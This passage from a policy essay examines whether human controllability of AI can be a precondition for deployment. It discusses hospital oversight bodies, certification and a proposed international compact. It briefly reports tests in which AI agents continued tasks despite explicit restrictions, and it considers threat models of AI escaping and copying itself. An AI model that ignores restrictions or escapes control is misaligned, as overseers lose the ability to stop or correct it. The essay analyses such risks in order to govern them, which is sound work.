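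Yampolskiy quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever invent, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who says that when a proof shows that no method of a certain type can solve a problem, we should look for methods of other types. Yampolskiy answers that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable. That seems a fair reply to someone who promises a controllable superintelligence, but the developer of a hospital scheduling agent only has to show that people can control that agent.

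Partial control can also be enough, depending on how bad a failure would be. Suppose that an AI agent goes seriously wrong on a share $m$ of its tasks, and that people or monitoring software fail to stop it in time in a share $s$ of those cases. It then does serious harm on a share

$$ms$$

of its tasks. If $m$ is 1 in 10,000 and $s$ is 1 in 100, this is one task in a million. An agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a year in a hospital would do serious harm about once a decade, which might be much better than the staff do now. But if a single failure could be catastrophic for everyone, the same figures would be intolerable, because a million independent tasks would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Yampolskiy accepts that a system with limited autonomy could be very beneficial at limited risk, but denies that there is any such thing as partial safety where humanity's survival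 is at stake.

His recommendations are accordingly milder than his conclusion. He would consider limited moratoriums and bans on certain types of AI, and suggests building collections of powerful but narrow systems instead of one general system. He also wants people to be able to undo a decision to put AI in control.

### Proposals at three scales

Most people who propose controllability as a condition think developers can meet it, at least for some systems. *AI Ethics 2.0*, an editorial by Liao and Blumenthal-Barby in the July 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, calls for every hospital to have a body that can refuse or suspend an AI system. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) calls for "human controllability as a prerequisite" for future systems and recommends certifying them before use. In November 2026 the British government proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement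 between states. Any such condition needs someone to test the system, a measure to test it against and someone with the power to refuse it.

| | Hospital bodies | National certification | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The hospital, using audit rights in its contracts | A certifier that Liu and Xu do not name | Independent experts |
| Against what measure | Left to each hospital | Better performance than people in similar situations | Standards still to come |
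| Who can say no | The hospital body | Presumably a regulator | Nobody, as announced so far |

### A hospital body that can suspend a system

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby argue that AI agents need different governance from older medical software. Agents change after approval, carry out long chains of actions, affect one another and pose different risks in different settings. One of their examples is TrustedMDT, a system on trial at Oxford University Hospitals. One agent summarises a cancer patient's records, a second determines the cancer's stage and a third drafts a treatment plan for the doctors. If the first agent left out a scan, the second might choose the wrong stage and the third might draft a plan that would be sensible only if that stage were correct. A committee that had approved each agent separately could easily miss this risk.

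They therefore propose a standing body with ethical, clinical and technical expertise, separate from the hospital's IT committee. It would have the authority to approve a system, attach conditions, suspend it or withdraw it, and would keep reviewing systems after approval. The hospital would plan its response to incidents before using a system, and clinicians could report failures without fear of punishment. Contracts would require suppliers to be transparent, accept audits and report incidents, and would clearly divide liability.

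Few hospitals are ready to oversee AI agents. According to Liao and Blumenthal-Barby, only 18 per cent of health systems have an organisation-wide AI governance strategy, while 43 per cent of those in one survey were already piloting AI agents. The average time they take to buy an AI product has fallen from 8.0 to 6.6 months. This leaves less time for review, although scrutiny may not have got worse, since hospitals may have become better at buying. Only 3 per cent had agents in live clinical workflows, so most could still set up a governance body before agents become part of routine care.

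The editorial does not specify how badly a system must perform before the body suspends it. Even with a clear threshold, one hospital might take a long time to notice a problem. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 1 to 2 per cent. The hospital would have to check roughly 800 cases to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. At ten cases a week, that would take a year and a half. Forty hospitals that pooled their results could do it in two weeks, so a national register of errors might help these bodies more than additional members would.

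A body's power to refuse also depends on the hospital's alternatives. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby note that Epic, which supplies software to about 38 per cent of US inpatient facilities, now offers its own AI agents. A hospital that keeps all its records with Epic may find it hard to reject these agents. Its contract should let it switch them off without losing access to the records, and its staff must still be able to do the work without them. The hospital could test both by switching the agents off for a day of its choosing.

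### Certification before use

Liu and Xu would require developers to design systems from the start so that people can intervene, and to ensure that people still can as the system learns. Their proposal for certification draws on the engineer Mary Cummings, who proposed in 2019 that autonomous weapons should have to pass strict tests before use. People would decide which targets are lawful, and the tests would have to show that the weapon identifies those targets more reliably than a person would. Liu and Xu would extend this kind of certification to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

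This is a good test of performance but a poor test of control. A weapon could identify targets better than any soldier and still be impossible to recall. A certifier would also need to test whether people can stop the system, how long that takes, and what state the system is in afterwards.

Certification also fits badly with another of their recommendations, that AI should only support human decisions in high-risk tasks such as surgery. If tests show that a machine performs a task better than people do, requiring a person to make every final decision may lose that benefit. It would be more consistent to let certification replace the approval of individual decisions while people kept the power to stop the machine.

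A government can test AI systems without having the power to block their release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines advanced models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A drug company generally cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Making controllability a real precondition would require a similar rule for AI, so that a developer who refused a test could not release the system. Green would place a comparable burden of proof on public agencies that want to use an algorithm.

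### The Manchester Compact

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Burnham warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He had been presenting Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement since September 2026. Britain will seek the agreement in 2027, when it presides over the G20.

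The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

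The first of these comes closest to controllability. Much like the ISO/IEC definition, it covers the ability both to see what a system is doing and to intervene. But the announcement does not specify what should happen to a system that falls short. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could provide a way to measure controllability. Controllability will still be an aim rather than a condition unless the final agreement also requires states to prohibit the release of systems that fail.

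The effect of Burnham's principle depends on how strictly governments read "always". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. If control means a reliable guarantee, the principle would therefore stop companies from building such systems for now. But almost any developer could comply if control means having an off switch and a person to press it, even one whose switch would fail when needed.

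The principle does not currently bind British companies either. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Common rules would prevent British companies from facing restrictions that their rivals do not. But negotiations could take years, and a domestic law would let Britain try out a test and a power of refusal before asking other countries to adopt them.

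### Who holds the controls

A system that reliably obeys gives power to whoever it obeys. A government that wants to break the law usually needs soldiers, officials and engineers to help, and some of them may refuse, while perfectly controllable AI agents would not refuse. A strict controllability rule could therefore make it easier for a small group to seize power, or for an employer to do something its staff would have resisted.

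This is a serious objection to letting one person or office direct a powerful system, but the original argument requires only that somebody can stop or correct the system. Several independent bodies could each have the power to stop it, and the law could limit what anyone could order it to do. The power to stop a system can also be abused. For example, a supplier could threaten to shut down a hospital's agents in a dispute over fees. But this power is usually less dangerous than the power to command, at least where people can manage without the system for a while.

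Controlled systems can also serve bad ends, as with the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) warns that control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices. Yampolskiy sees a dilemma. If AI resists malicious orders, the rest of us lose some freedom to use it as we wish, and if it does not, malicious people can use it too. But a small loss of freedom may be well worth it. A car that stops on request but refuses to drive into a crowd takes little legitimate freedom from its owner. A controllability test does not assess a system's purpose, so a regulator or ethics committee would have to review that separately.

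### Rivals who do not comply

A hospital that rejects an unsafe system protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do, but a country that refuses to build a dangerous system is still at risk if another country builds one. It may also fall behind economically and militarily. The G20 cannot force its members to keep an agreement.

Yampolskiy argues that nobody, including its builders, benefits from uncontrolled AI. If every government believed this, each would have a selfish reason to hold back, and the main purpose of an agreement would be to reassure them that the others were holding back too. But a government that thinks the risk is small will see an advantage in going ahead, and the evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed is probably too weak to change its mind. Better evidence about loss of control would therefore make an agreement easier to reach as well as to design.

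### The lack of an agreed measure

Researchers are still proposing ways to measure controllability in AI agents. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a controllable system as one that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that works normally when nobody intervenes. In their tests, agents often continued a task despite an explicit restriction, and extra safeguards helped only a little. The definition is more useful to a tester than a general demand for human control, but it does not specify how reliable these controls must be.

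Testing also has limits that a better definition would not remove. Even thousands of successful stops in tests are good evidence that a system can be stopped in real use only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For instance, to find out whether a system could escape and copy itself across the internet, they might have to give it a real chance to do so.

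For such systems, a strict demand for proof amounts to a ban until someone finds another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the system's design. Yampolskiy would welcome such a ban, while people who expect great benefits from those systems would think it gives up too much. For less dangerous systems, a regulator could proceed in stages, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals. This is a sensible way to learn about a system as long as people can recover from a failure at each stage.
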